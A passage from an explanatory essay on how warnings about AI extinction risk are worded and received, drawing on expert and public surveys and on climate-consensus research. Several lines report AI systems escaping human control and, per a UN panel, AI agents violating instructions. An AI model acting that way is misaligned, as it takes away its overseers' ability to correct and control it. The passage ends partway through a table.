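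*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) reports the 38% figure more carefully, keeping both "e.g., human extinction" and the condition that someone builds AI able to outperform humans on all tasks. This wording is accurate but far too long for a slide.

Professional forecasters can make the same kind of mistake. The Forecasting Research Institute asked a later expert panel to guess what share of the panel would say, in 2030, that AI progress had been rapid. The average guess was 23%, which the Institute first reported as the probability of rapid progress. It corrected the wording after readers objected, as one of them recounts under *Introducing LEAP* (2025).

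### The numbers of 2026

Newer figures are mostly higher, but few of them measure the same thing. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) charts a survey of experts by MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland. The experts put the likelihood of catastrophic harm from 2025 to 2030, if companies carry on as they are, at 21.5% for dangerous AI capabilities and 12.8% for false information. The 21.5% is for catastrophe, while the 5% from 2023 was for extinction or something close to it, so a reader who compared the two would wrongly conclude that the danger had quadrupled.

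Who answers can matter as much as what the question is. At a public event at Harvard, the audience's median answer to an adapted version of the 5% question was in the 40% to 60% band. These people had chosen to attend a talk on the subject, they picked from preset bands, and the question now referred to "unimpeded" AI development. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, three-quarters of the participants in a forecasting survey put the chance of "extremely bad" outcomes above 10%. Epoch AI describes their views as fairly common within the AI safety community.

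Individuals have also started to state numbers in public. Insiders call such a number their "p(doom)", short for "probability of doom". The first three below are from September 2026, after Coxon resigned from Anthropic, and come from a note in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026).

| Who | Number | Of what | By when | On what condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | Over 10% | Extinction | Within a decade | None given |
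| Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind | About 50% | Extinction | Not given | None given |
| Marcus Williams, OpenAI | 70% (reported) | Extinction | Within three years | No regulation or coordinated slowdown |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | 10–25% | A catastrophe on the scale of civilisation | Not given | None given |

Hubinger's and Irving's figures differ by a factor of five but may be compatible. If the risk is 10% in every decade, the chance of surviving seven decades is 0.9 to the seventh power, or about 48%, which leaves a 52% chance of extinction. Williams's 70% is the most alarming figure and also the most conditional, because it assumes no regulation or slowdown. Someone who saw a 50% chance of regulation or a slowdown, and was sure it would prevent extinction, would put the overall risk at 35%.

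Hinton has put his own estimate of the risk at between 10% and 20%. He also told CNN that anybody who gives such a probability is "really just making a wild guess". A listener may well remember the estimate and forget the caveat, because "10% to 20%" sounds like the result of a calculation.

### What the reader gets from a number

A number removes some of the vagueness in "the risk of extinction". A signer who commits to 5% can't mean one in a billion, and can't later say, as Schneier did, that extinction was never part of the concern. Readers can use the number in calculations, compare it with the risks they already accept, and ask the signer for reasons.

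People who are given the risk of extinction as a number may still not know what to do about it. In experiments with forecasts, Collins and Mandel (2019), in *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers*, found that numbers convey the probability more clearly, while words better convey the implied recommendation. For example, "There is a real risk that the dam will fail" sounds like advice to act, while "The chance that the dam will fail is 5%" can reassure one person and prompt another to leave.

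Collins and Mandel also found that when an event happened despite being given a low probability, forecasters who had used numbers were judged more credible than those who had used words. When the event did not happen, forecasters who had used words were judged more credible. Only the second result can apply to forecasts of human extinction, because nobody would be left to judge the forecaster if it happened.

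A short warning could state the AI Impacts result as "In 2023, half of 1,321 AI researchers put the chance of AI ever causing human extinction or permanent disempowerment at 5% or more." That sentence is 23 words long, one more than the 2023 statement, so a warning of that length would have no room for a call to action.

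## How good is the comparison with climate change and climate misinformation?

"Half of AI researchers put the risk at 5% or more" is a claim about experts rather than about AI. Psychologists call a statement of how many experts agree on something a consensus message. Climate campaigners have used these messages for years, most often saying that 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are changing the climate, and psychologists have tested the climate version on many thousands of people.

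People who warn of AI risk have good reason to look at research on climate communication. AI and climate change are both large dangers, most of the harm lies in the future, and some people deny that the danger exists. Hardly anyone can check the science alone, so the public relies on experts and on its impression of whether they agree. *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change*, an essay from the time of the 2023 call for a six-month pause, says that climate change began to look serious in the 1950s, when it was hard to picture a way out. In *Notes from the other existential risk*, someone who has spent most of a career getting people to care about the climate finds the form of the AI debates "quite familiar" and warns that AI may leave less time. The University of Waterloo has advertised a student project to apply lessons from climate communication, such as finding messengers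 people trust, to existential risk from AI.

### Where the 97% comes from

In 2013, a group of volunteers called the Consensus Project sorted the abstracts of about 12,000 climate papers. About a third took a position on the cause of global warming, and 97% of those attributed it to humans. Other researchers have surveyed climate scientists and found similar agreement. *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (Većkalov, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) puts the agreement in the peer-reviewed literature at between 97% and 99.9%.

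The public usually greatly underestimates how many scientists agree about climate change. Većkalov and colleagues cite recent surveys in six European countries, where average guesses ranged from 65% in the United Kingdom to 71% in Ireland. If people doubt climate change partly because they think scientists are divided, correcting their guess should reduce their doubt.

The psychologist Sander van der Linden and his colleagues turned this idea into the "gateway belief" model. The gateway is a person's estimate of how many scientists agree, which the message has to raise before it can change anything else. In the model, a higher estimate makes the person more likely to believe that climate change is real and caused by humans, and more worried about it. Belief and worry then increase support for public action.

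The effect of a message shrinks at each step. Researchers often measure effects in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's answers vary. In an invented example, a message raises perceived consensus by 0.5 standard deviations. If a rise of one standard deviation in perceived consensus raises belief by 0.2, belief goes up by 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. If a rise of one standard deviation in belief raises support for action by 0.5, support goes up by only 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05.

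The largest test so far found roughly this pattern. Većkalov and colleagues recruited 10,527 people in 27 countries and randomly gave them the 97% message, a longer message or an unrelated control text. The table compares people who read the 97% message with the control group. The last column converts each effect into a share, assuming that answers follow a bell curve. A share of 50% means no effect.

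| Outcome | Effect in standard deviations | Share of the control group that the average message reader exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived consensus | 0.47 | 68% |
| Belief that humans are the main cause | 0.10 | 54% |
| Belief that climate change is real | 0.06 | 52% |
| Worry | 0.05 | 52% |
| Support for public action | 0.02 | 51% |

The message changed how much people thought scientists agreed far more than it changed their own views about the climate, and it had no clear direct effect on support for action. Two earlier meta-analyses, which pool the results of many experiments, found a similar pattern, with effect sizes of 0.56 for perceived consensus and about 0.1 for belief and worry. The people in the 27-country test were not typical. Two-thirds had a degree, and their initial estimates of the consensus were on average only 12 points below the true figure, so a less informed public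 would have more to learn.

The message corrected the estimates of people who distrust climate scientists more than the estimates of people who trust them. There was weaker evidence that it also corrected estimates more among people on the political right. Both groups had started with lower estimates, so they had further to move.

### Kahan's objection

Dan Kahan of Yale University criticised the evidence for the model in *The “Gateway Belief” illusion* (2017). He reanalysed a 2015 experiment in which van der Linden's team had reported that the message increased beliefs about climate change and, through them, support for action. Kahan objected that the team had not reported the simplest comparison, between people who saw the message and the control group. The two groups did not differ significantly in their beliefs or their support. He argued that a badly specified statistical model had hidden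 this.

A model with several steps can produce an indirect effect even when the groups have the same average support for action. The message raises perceived consensus, and people who think the consensus is high tend to support action, so multiplying the two coefficients gives a positive number. But some of those people may think the consensus is high because they already support action and like to think that scientists agree with them. Random assignment does not rule this out, because it determined only who saw the message.

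Van der Linden and his colleagues replied in *Gateway illusion or cultural cognition confusion?* that the message had directly influenced key beliefs and had a significant indirect influence on support, and that a large replication supported their findings. In an overview of the dispute, Landrum and Slater call the influence of consensus messages on public opinion "hotly debated".

The 27-country test shows that both sides were partly right. The message does change beliefs a little, but Kahan was right to doubt that it increases support much. Small experiments were unlikely to settle the matter, because detecting an effect of 0.1 four times out of five takes nearly 1,600 people in each group. Većkalov and colleagues had about 3,500 per group.

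Another objection is that people who have just read "97%" may only be repeating the number, because they remember it or want to please the experimenter. *Beyond Memory and Experimenter Demand* reports that the message still reduced misperceptions when the researchers assumed that every answer at or near 97% was this kind of repetition. People who answered exactly 97% also said they were more persuaded, and changed their own beliefs slightly more, than people who gave another number, which is the opposite of what would have happened if they had only been repeating the number.

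### A petition signed by Charles Darwin

In real life, people hear conflicting claims about whether scientists agree on climate change. In *Inoculating the Public against Misinformation about Climate Change*, van der Linden, Leiserowitz and colleagues (2017) tested what happens when people hear both sides. They first showed six common misleading claims to a representative sample of 1,000 Americans, who found the claim that there is no scientific consensus the most familiar and the most convincing.

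The main experiment used a real example of that claim, the Oregon Petition. According to its website, more than 31,000 American scientists had signed a statement that there was no evidence of a coming catastrophe from carbon dioxide. The names included Charles Darwin and members of the Spice Girls. Anyone with a science degree could count as a scientist, and fewer than 1% of the signers had a background in climate or atmospheric science.

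The researchers also tested inoculation, which means warning people about a misleading argument and rebutting it before they encounter it. The name comes from vaccination, in which a weakened virus prepares the body for the real one. In the short version, the researchers warned readers that "some politically motivated groups use misleading tactics" to suggest that scientists disagree, then reminded them that there is virtually no disagreement. In the long version, they also told readers about the petition's fake names and unqualified signers.

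Before and after reading, the 2,167 participants, recruited online, estimated the percentage of scientists who agree that humans are causing climate change. To disguise the purpose, the researchers told them they would get one of 20 topics at random. The table shows the average change in their estimates, in percentage points.

| What people saw | Everyone | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
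|---|---|---|---|---|
| A word puzzle (control) | +0.4 | +0.7 | −0.7 | +1.9 |
| A pie chart with the 97% message | +19.7 | +15.8 | +19.1 | +23.0 |
| The petition | −9.0 | −9.1 | −8.5 | −9.0 |
| The pie chart, then the petition | About 0 | +0.6 | +1.6 | −8.0 |
| The pie chart, the short warning, then the petition | +6.5 | +4.5 | +7.0 | +6.9 |
| The pie chart, both warnings, then the petition | +12.7 | +11.1 | +12.8 | +10.8 |

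The petition almost exactly cancelled the effect of the consensus message. The short warning preserved a third of that effect, and the two warnings together preserved nearly two-thirds.

Van der Linden and colleagues conclude that inoculation worked equally well across the political spectrum, which is true of the points gained. But among people given both warnings, Democrats kept 70% of the pie chart's effect and Republicans kept 47%. Chance could explain much of this difference, because the 390 Republicans were split into six groups of perhaps 65 each.

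The warnings also repeated the consensus message, so people who saw both had read several statements that scientists agree before they read one that scientists disagree. Repetition alone may explain some of the protection. Separating its effect from that of the warning would require another group who read the consensus message several times without any warning. The researchers asked for the second estimate straight away, so they could not measure how long the protection lasts.

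The consensus message on its own slightly increased support for public action, but the treatments had no notable effect on belief or worry. By contrast, the 27-country test found small gains in belief and none in support. Such differences are to be expected with effects this small and groups of about 360 people.

A second experiment supports the basic idea. *Neutralizing misinformation through inoculation* assigned 392 Americans to read a warning, text from the petition's website, both or neither. Warning people about a misleading technique beforehand reduced its influence. An advantage of this design is that the warning was not combined with a separate consensus message. More recently, PsyPost's *New evidence for the gateway misbelief model* reported on a study of the gateway idea in reverse, in which misinformation distorts people's view of how much scientists agree.

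### Would a stronger word help?

Campaigners who find "climate change" too mild often prefer "climate crisis" or "climate emergency". The longer message in the 27-country test is relevant to this choice because it included both the 97% agreement and the finding that 88% of surveyed IPCC authors consider climate change a crisis.

Adding the 88% agreement on a crisis had no measurable effect. Compared with the 97% message alone, it changed belief in a crisis by −0.02 standard deviations, worry by −0.01 and support for action by 0.00. One reason may be that people already had a fair idea of the agreement on a crisis, underestimating it by only four percentage points overall. Germans slightly overestimated it. Većkalov and colleagues also suggest that 88% may not be high enough to convince people, because even a little perceived dissent among scientists can weaken a message.

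This tested an extra fact rather than a name. To isolate the name, researchers would have to give one group "the climate crisis" and another "climate change" in an otherwise identical sentence. Even then, the two names may not mean the same thing. "Global warming" refers to rising temperatures, while "climate change" also covers changes in rainfall and storms. A person can doubt one and accept the other without being confused by the wording, most easily during a cold winter. Comparing "extinction" with "catastrophe" in a warning about AI would have the same problem, because the two words mean different things.

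### Signatures and shares

The 2023 statement on AI resembles the Oregon Petition more than it resembles a 97% message. The statement and the petition each consist of a claim and a list of names, and neither includes the number of people who declined to sign or were never asked. Signatures from 400 experts would show that at least 80% of a field of 500 agree with a warning, but only that at least 1% of a field of 40,000 do.

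The Center for AI Safety's list is much better than the petition's because the Center verified its signatures. The Center also claimed only that many experts take the risk of extinction seriously, which a few hundred well-chosen names are enough to show. The petition's organisers used their list to deny a consensus among climate scientists, although hardly any of the signers were climate scientists. A reader who takes the AI statement as proof that most experts agree with it is making the same kind of inference that the petition was designed to encourage.

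A true consensus message about AI would need a survey, and the results are hard to summarise because AI researchers' estimates of the risk range from zero to more than half. It is also less clear than in climate science who counts as an expert. Climate scientists study the climate, but an AI researcher who makes image recognition more accurate may know little about how a future AI would behave or how governments would respond to it.

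Telling people that about 60% of experts agree may strengthen a warning less than campaigners hope. In *Surveys on the Existence of Extraterrestrial Intelligent Life and Effects of Revealing* (2025), researchers told the public that 58.2% of experts believe in intelligent life elsewhere. Almost 95% of the 5,106 people who took in the figure already thought that such life definitely or probably exists. After they learned the experts' view, the share who answered "definitely" fell from 60.5% to 55.7%, and most of those who gave up that answer moved to "probably". The effect was tiny, but its direction makes sense, because people who are surer than the experts have a reason to become less sure.

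*Changes in perceived scientific consensus shift beliefs about climate change* reports an experiment in which participants read that either 97% or 63% of climate scientists agreed, or read similar statements about the safety of genetically modified food. Their beliefs shifted with the consensus they perceived. An accurate figure for AI could therefore make people more or less concerned, depending on how much agreement they had assumed. Communicators who want only to increase concern would be tempted to withhold a figure that reduced it.

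### How the assessments word the danger

Climate scientists have thermometer records going back more than a century, and they can compare old forecasts with what happened. Extinction from AI would involve more capable systems than exist today, so researchers have no trend in the harm itself to measure. They can measure how capable AI systems are and how often they disobey instructions in tests, but they need further argument to conclude from those results that a catastrophe could happen.

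Climate scientists also have the IPCC. The Ethics Centre in Australia contrasts the IPCC, the Paris Agreement and hundreds of billions of dollars of climate spending with the "handful of underfunded national AI Safety Institutes" that work on loss of control over AI. The Waterloo project likewise starts from the lack of large institutions for AI.

That gap has narrowed. Governments at a 2023 summit in Britain commissioned a regular review of the evidence. The second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), appeared in February 2026 and drew on more than 100 experts and on advisers nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations. The senior advisers included Hinton, who signed the extinction statement, but also Arvind Narayanan, who had criticised it, and Thomas Dietterich, who had refused to answer the survey questions on extinction.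 Van der Linden was an informal reviewer.

Such a varied group was unlikely to agree on a probability, and the report's key points on loss of control don't include one. Bengio and colleagues write that expert opinion on the likelihood "varies greatly". Some experts consider loss of control implausible, while others think it likely enough to deserve attention because the outcome could be as severe as the "marginalisation or extinction of humanity". The report's summary of the risk is "uncertain likelihood but potentially extreme severity".

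Unlike the IPCC's "very likely", "uncertain likelihood" has no numerical range, so someone who puts the risk from AI at 0.01% and someone who puts it at 50% could both accept it. The advantage of the longer text is that readers learn experts disagree, and why. Bengio and colleagues trace the disagreement to three questions: what future AI will be able to do, whether it will tend to use those abilities against human control, and where people will deploy it. A climate forecast also depends on what people do, but physicists know much more about how carbon dioxide behaves than anyone knows about the goals of a future AI.

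The report also distinguishes present from future risk, which the 2023 statement does not. Bengio and colleagues judged, from evidence published before December 2025, that AI systems at the time lacked the capabilities to cause a loss of control but were improving in relevant areas. They describe an "evidence dilemma" for governments, which may adopt useless or harmful rules if they act early and may leave society exposed if they wait for proof. Climate negotiators faced a version of this dilemma in the 1980s, though they had more time to gather evidence.

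In 2025, the United Nations created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a permanent body with 40 members and a mandate to document both scientific consensus and disagreement. In the executive summary of its first report (2026), the panel warned that the gap between AI's capabilities and ways of managing the risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". It also said that there are "no scientific guarantees" that AI agents (systems that can plan and act on their own) will not violate instructions, and that evidence of violations is accumulating. The summary does not mention extinction, and its "may" is as open to interpretation as the "could" in the engineers' letter about the dam.

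Alexander Haddow hesitated over the Russell–Einstein Manifesto because he could not accept every word. Members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI avoided this problem by declaring broad agreement with their report and stating that no member had to endorse every point. Readers can accept this in a long report, but not in a single sentence, where each point is too large a part of the whole. According to the panel's *Preliminary Report* page, the next annual report will inform a meeting of governments in May 2027, so communicators will soon have a series of assessments to cite, as climate communicators do.

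### Who has an interest in doubt?

Fossil-fuel companies had an obvious reason to play down climate change, and some paid for campaigns to make the science look unsettled. By contrast, the heads of leading AI companies signed a warning about their own field in 2023. Kayser-Bril bases his charge against them on this difference.

The contrast is real but incomplete. Meta's leaders did not sign, and the investor Marc Andreessen likened the fears to past panics. Company heads who accept that a risk exists may still resist particular rules or deny that their next model is dangerous, just as an oil executive today might accept climate change but oppose a carbon tax.

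The difference matters most for inoculation. The short warning in the 2017 experiment was fair because it defended a well-established fact. AI experts do disagree, so a campaigner who adapted the warning to AI would mislead people by telling them that anyone who reports disagreement among experts is trying to deceive them. Critics could also inoculate people, by warning that AI companies talk about extinction to sell their products. People who believed this might then dismiss a sound argument from a scientist with nothing to sell.

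Warnings about techniques are safer to borrow from climate communication than warnings about people. For example, the warning that a list of signatures does not show how many experts agree is true whoever collected the names. It would help a reader judge the Oregon Petition, the 2023 statement and any rival list that sceptics of AI risk might publish.

Some people who worry about AI would rather avoid the comparison with climate change. American opinion on the climate is divided by party, and a warning about AI that uses similar language may attract the same opponents. Others object that climate change has far more evidence behind it, so the comparison invites people to treat doubts about AI as a kind of denial. People who reject the measured warming of the past century are ignoring observations, but the claim that AI will cause extinction is a forecast on which experts disagree widely, so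 doubts about it deserve an argument in reply.

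## What does the public mean by agreeing with the extinction statement?

Within days of the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) launching its 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI, most Americans had an opinion on it. In *US public perception of CAIS statement and the risk of extinction* (2023), Jamie Elsey and David Moss of the research organisation Rethink Priorities estimate that 59% of American adults agreed with the 22-word statement, 26% disagreed and 12% were neutral.

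Elsey and Moss ran their survey on 2 and 3 June 2023 through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. The invitation mentioned only "current attitudes", so people with a special interest in AI could not pick it out. Of the 2,503 people who started, 2,407 finished and passed two attention checks.

People who sign up to Prolific are not a random sample of the country, so Elsey and Moss adjusted the results. They estimated how answers varied with age, sex, race, income, education, party and state, then predicted how each type of person would answer and weighted the predictions by each type's share of the population. This corrects for having too many graduates in the sample, for example, but not for any differences between graduates who take paid surveys and other graduates.

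People aged 18 to 24 disagreed most, though a majority of every age group was in favour.

### Saying yes to a survey

Some of the 59% may have agreed because of acquiescence bias, the tendency of people in surveys to answer "agree", "true" or "yes" more often than "disagree", "false" or "no", whatever the question is about. This bias can raise the apparent number of believers in some conspiracy theories by more than half. Suppose, for illustration, that 15% of people would agree with any reasonable-sounding sentence. Of every 100 people surveyed, 59 agreed with the statement, and 15 of those would have agreed regardless of what it said. That would leave 44 of the other 85, or 52%, who meant it.

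Researchers can measure the bias by showing a random half of the sample the opposite sentence, in this case "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should not be a global priority". If 40% of that half agreed, the 59% would be much weaker evidence of public agreement. Elsey and Moss report no such test. They also asked whether people supported the statement, and 58% did, but this doesn't rule out the bias, because the same people answered both questions and "support" is as easy to say as "agree".

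Acquiescence bias is likely to matter most when people have not thought about a subject. The polling company YouGov chose Britain's membership of the European Convention on Human Rights for an experiment on question wording because the average person has no strong prior view of it. The average person probably had no strong prior view of extinction from AI in June 2023 either. But the bias doesn't appear everywhere. Wessman (2023), in *Investigating acquiescence response bias in a few Swedish questions*, found the reverse: people gave more positive answers on average when the answer options were written for the particular question than when they were asked to agree or disagree. There is therefore no standard amount to subtract from the 59%.

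### Why some people disagreed

Moss and his colleagues then showed the statement to 1,101 other Americans and asked them to explain their answers. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* sorts the explanations given by the 342 who disagreed. One explanation could count under several reasons, and the shares are not weighted to match the population. The last column compares each reason with the wording of the statement.

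| Reason for disagreeing | Share of the 342 | Disagreement or misreading? |
|---|---|---|
| Other priorities are more important | 36% | Either; many took "alongside" to mean "equal to" |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23.4% | Disagreement |
| AI is not a threat yet | 21.6% | Either; many took the statement to be about today's AI |
| People will control AI | 8.8% | Disagreement |
| AI has benefits | 8.8% | Mostly misreading; the signers did not deny it |
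| AI is incapable of harm | 5% | Disagreement |
| The fear comes from science fiction | 2.9% | Disagreement |

One respondent wrote "It's not nuclear war bad," and another was "not sure the risks are all equivalent". The signers had not written that the risks were equivalent, so these two people may not have disagreed with the statement itself. Someone who wants governments to deal with climate change first, however, may have understood the statement and still disagreed with it. The researchers did not count these two groups separately. Respondents below the median age mentioned other priorities much more often than older ones (43.3% against 27.8%), and climate change came up especially often. The drafters had left climate change out, perhaps to avoid losing signatures, and this may have reduced agreement among the young.

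The "not yet" answers have a similar mixture. One person explained, "I can't even get Siri to reliable dictate my text messages", which treats the statement as a warning about current AI. Another remembered writing a research paper in 1984 about how AI would destroy humanity. Moss was struck by how many people inferred from AI being harmless now that nobody needs to worry about it yet. They may have assumed that there would be time to react later, in which case they understood the signers but disagreed with them.

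People who trusted in human control, or thought AI incapable of harm, noticed and rejected the presupposition that Bruce Schneier missed when he signed. Some did so for poor reasons. One wrote that AI "will only do as programed", although modern AI systems learn most of their behaviour from data and often surprise the people who built them. Clearer wording would not correct that mistake, because it is about AI rather than the sentence. But another person in this group clearly misread the sentence, writing that if AI is regulated, "it does not need to be extinct". The drafters never specified whose extinction they meant, and this reader seems to have thought they wanted to get rid of AI.

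Moss cautions that people may not know their real reasons and may give one that sounds sensible when asked. Someone who dislikes alarming headlines might write that climate change is more urgent, but still disagree if the statement mentioned climate change. Others may have several objections and write down only one.

The researchers did not sort the explanations of people who agreed, because many only repeated that AI was a risk. One person wrote, "It has a lot of risk potential, so it should be taken seriously." Like Schneier, this person agreed without mentioning extinction. Misreadings may therefore have raised the 59% who agreed as well as the 26% who disagreed, but only misreadings among those who disagreed have been studied.

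### Agreement and probability

Elsey and Moss also asked people for the percentage chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median answer was 15% and the mean 26%, but the most common answer was about 1%, and 13% said there was no chance. Accurate news reports could therefore give very different impressions of public opinion, depending on which figure they used.

These estimates are not very stable. In April 2023, Rethink Priorities asked about the next 10 and 50 years and offered phrases instead of percentages. Only 9% of respondents thought extinction from AI was at least "moderately likely" within 10 years, and 22% thought so for 50 years. College graduates in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey gave percentages, and their median estimate for extinction from AI by 2100 was 2%. Elsey and Moss warn that people who answer with a number may not fully grasp what it implies.

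A survey of a Harvard audience in March 2026 shows more directly that people can agree with the statement at very different probabilities. Nate Soares gave a short talk on the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky about the danger of AI, then answered questions and counterarguments from Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist. Soares and Kestin surveyed the audience before and after the event, and 89 people answered both times. They report the results in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*.

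Agreement with the 22-word statement rose from 93% to 96% after the talk, a difference of about three people. The audience's median estimate of the probability of extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%. Before the talk, 43% of the audience put that probability below 40%, but only 7% did not agree with the statement. So at least 36% agreed with it while thinking the outcome less likely than not.

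The rise in the median from 50% to 70% makes the change in people's views look larger than it was. Those figures are the midpoints of neighbouring answer bands, so 20 points was the smallest rise the median could show. The mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of people stayed in the same band. Agreement, at 93%, had little room to rise, but the share who agreed "strongly" went from 73% to 85%, so the talk also affected how people felt about the priority.

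The audience had chosen to come, and only about half of the roughly 180 people answered both surveys. Some may have felt they ought to raise their estimates after listening to the author, who was also one of the researchers. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject before, 60% raised their estimates by at least one band. Of the 10 who called themselves experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them.

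Kestin and Soares also collected earlier results for the same 22-word statement. In July 2023, 70% of 1,001 American voters agreed with it, and in 2024 about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates did. The 2026 audience came from much the same place as the undergraduates, but its level of agreement was more than 50 points higher. Two years of progress in AI may explain part of that gap, but most of it is probably due to who attended.

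### Before anyone mentions AI

A person who agrees that AI could end humanity may never have thought about it before being asked. In the summer of 2024, Rethink Priorities asked 1,452 British adults to list the three things most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years, without suggesting any. After weighting, 9% named AI, compared with 58% for climate change, 42% for nuclear and similar weapons, and 25% for asteroids and other cosmic events.

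When YouGov gave Britons a list of possible causes in 2023, 17% picked AI, eight points more than in the other survey, which had no list. The real effect of the list may be larger. People in the YouGov poll picked about two causes each, while nearly everyone in the other survey wrote down three, which should have given AI a better chance of being named. Rethink Priorities offers two explanations. People may not think of AI by themselves but find it plausible once they see it, or they may think of it and leave it out for fear of looking silly. If the second is right, the drafters' idea of common knowledge applies to the public too, since people who knew that others worried about AI would be less embarrassed to write it down.

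People can also be quick to call a threat likely when a poll names it. In 2023, YouGov asked Americans about nine possible causes of human extinction, and 44% called AI at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity. For an alien invasion the figure was 25%, and for an act of God it was 62%.

Unprompted concern has grown. The Existential Risk Observatory, which tracks public awareness of the danger, has asked a similar open question in surveys of about 300 Americans each. The share who named AI, robots or computers was 7% in December 2022, 12% in April 2023, 15% in April 2024 and 24% in the latest survey. With samples of this size, chance could explain the rise from 12% to 15% but is unlikely to explain the rise from 15% to 24%. The organisation calls its method rough and says some people clearly don't take the questions seriously. One reader pointed out that people may know about the warnings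 and still think three other dangers are more likely.

### The polls of 2026

By autumn 2026 most Americans told pollsters they saw some danger to humanity from AI, but the share depended on the question. In March, YouGov asked about "a technology" without naming AI. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* reported an early-summer poll of 3,008 registered voters. Two more polls followed in September, after Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic had put extinction in the news. One was for Politico, reported in The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), and the other was Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

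| Poll | What people said | Share |
|---|---|---|
| YouGov, March | Concerned that a technology will end the human race | 41% |
| The Argument, May–June | Likely that humanity will go extinct because of AI | 27% |
| Politico, September | At least a moderate risk that advanced AI destroys humanity | 63% |
| Quinnipiac, September | Concerned that future AI "could potentially threaten human survival" | 73% |

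The 27% and 73% figures are more consistent than they look, because someone who thinks extinction is possible but improbable can be concerned that AI "could potentially" threaten survival without calling extinction likely. Rethink Priorities noted in 2023 that "concerned" is ambiguous, since people may be reporting how probable they think the outcome is, how bad it would be, or how anxious they feel. Some of the difference may also be due to a real change in opinion between June and September.

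Few people seem to have acted on the belief that AI is likely to cause extinction, at least before September. In The Argument's poll, only 6% of voters put AI among their two most important issues, and a quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but did not put AI in their top two. People also differ over which danger they mean. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about AI agents acting by themselves. The phrase "from AI" in the extinction statement covers both dangers.

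Liberals and conservatives have moved apart since 2023. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share who are concerned has risen from 42% to 61% among liberals, while among conservatives it was 45% and is now 44%. A partisan split may therefore be forming even if people avoid the comparison with climate change for fear of causing one, though the gap is still much narrower in some polls. In Politico's poll, 70% of people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 and 60% of those who voted for Donald Trump saw at least a moderate risk. The 2023 age pattern may also be out of date, because *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports that young adults are increasingly concerned about AI in general, and particularly about job loss.

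*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a late September poll of 2,140 adults by AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's research organisation NORC. In the poll, 64% said AI was developing too fast, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans. A quarter thought the pace was about right, and 8% thought it was too slow.

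Fewer people want a halt, and the share again depends on the options offered. In Politico's poll, people chose between pausing development and carrying on, and 48% chose the pause while 31% chose carrying on. Quinnipiac's poll had four options, and 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while 47% wanted them to slow down. Some of the people who chose the pause in Politico's poll would probably have chosen a slowdown if it had been an option. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* likewise reports that most Americans want slower development but not a stop.

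### The study nobody has done

These surveys all measure people's opinion of a sentence or of the danger, not what they think the sentence means. The closest research is on how people understand the word "AI". FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) found that the public did not have a good grasp of what AI is or how it works, and asked 250 people to define it before testing definitions on them. Second Raven's *What Do People Really Think About AI?* repeated an existing poll with 500 American adults, interviewed them about their answers, and found that they did not all have the same "AI" in mind.

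Nobody seems to have tested how the public understands the statement's 22 words. A researcher could show them to a representative sample and have people restate them in their own words before asking whether they agree. The researcher could then ask about points the wording leaves open, such as how likely the signers think extinction is, when it might happen, whether they mean today's AI, whether they consider AI as great a danger as nuclear war, and what they want done. The answers would show, for example, how many people take "mitigating" to mean "eliminating". Experimenters have compared how persuasive different warnings are, but a message can persuade people who have misunderstood it.

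A second group could read the same sentence with "alongside" replaced by "though not necessarily as great a danger as". If far fewer of them objected that AI is not as dangerous as nuclear war, the original wording caused the objection. If just as many did, they probably believe it, or would have found another reason to disagree.

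## Do warnings of extinction distract, persuade or mobilise people?

A warning can change what people think or do even if they misread it. It distracts them if it draws their attention away from other harms, persuades them if it changes their beliefs, and mobilises them if it gets them to do something, such as sign a petition. Any of these can happen without the others. Someone who reads the engineers' letter may come to believe that the dam is unsafe, but never go to a council meeting about it and worry as much as before about the school roof. In The Argument's poll, some voters thought extinction likely but left AI out of their top two issues, so something had persuaded them without mobilising them.

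### Five headlines about existential threats

Critics of the 2023 statement feared it would distract people from the harm AI already does. Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people in total between February and June 2024. All the participants were American except for 1,500 Britons in the second experiment. The researchers preregistered the experiments, recording their predictions before they collected any data.

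The researchers assigned people at random to four groups. Three groups each read five news headlines with their opening lines, about either existential threats from AI, the harm it does now, or its benefits. The control group read no headlines. To give invented examples, the first group might have read "Scientists Fear A.I. Could Escape Human Control" and the second "Hiring Software Turned Away Women, Audit Finds". The researchers started from real headlines and had ChatGPT rewrite them all in the style of the New York Times, so that they would differ in topic but not in style.

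Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely each outcome was within ten years and how large its impact would be. The table shows how the existential headlines changed these ratings. The last column adjusts for the number of hypotheses, which was 69 across the three experiments. With that many tests, chance alone would produce three or four apparent effects at the usual significance threshold.

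| What people rated | Experiment | Scale | Change | Clear after the correction? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | February | 1–5 | +0.28 | Yes |
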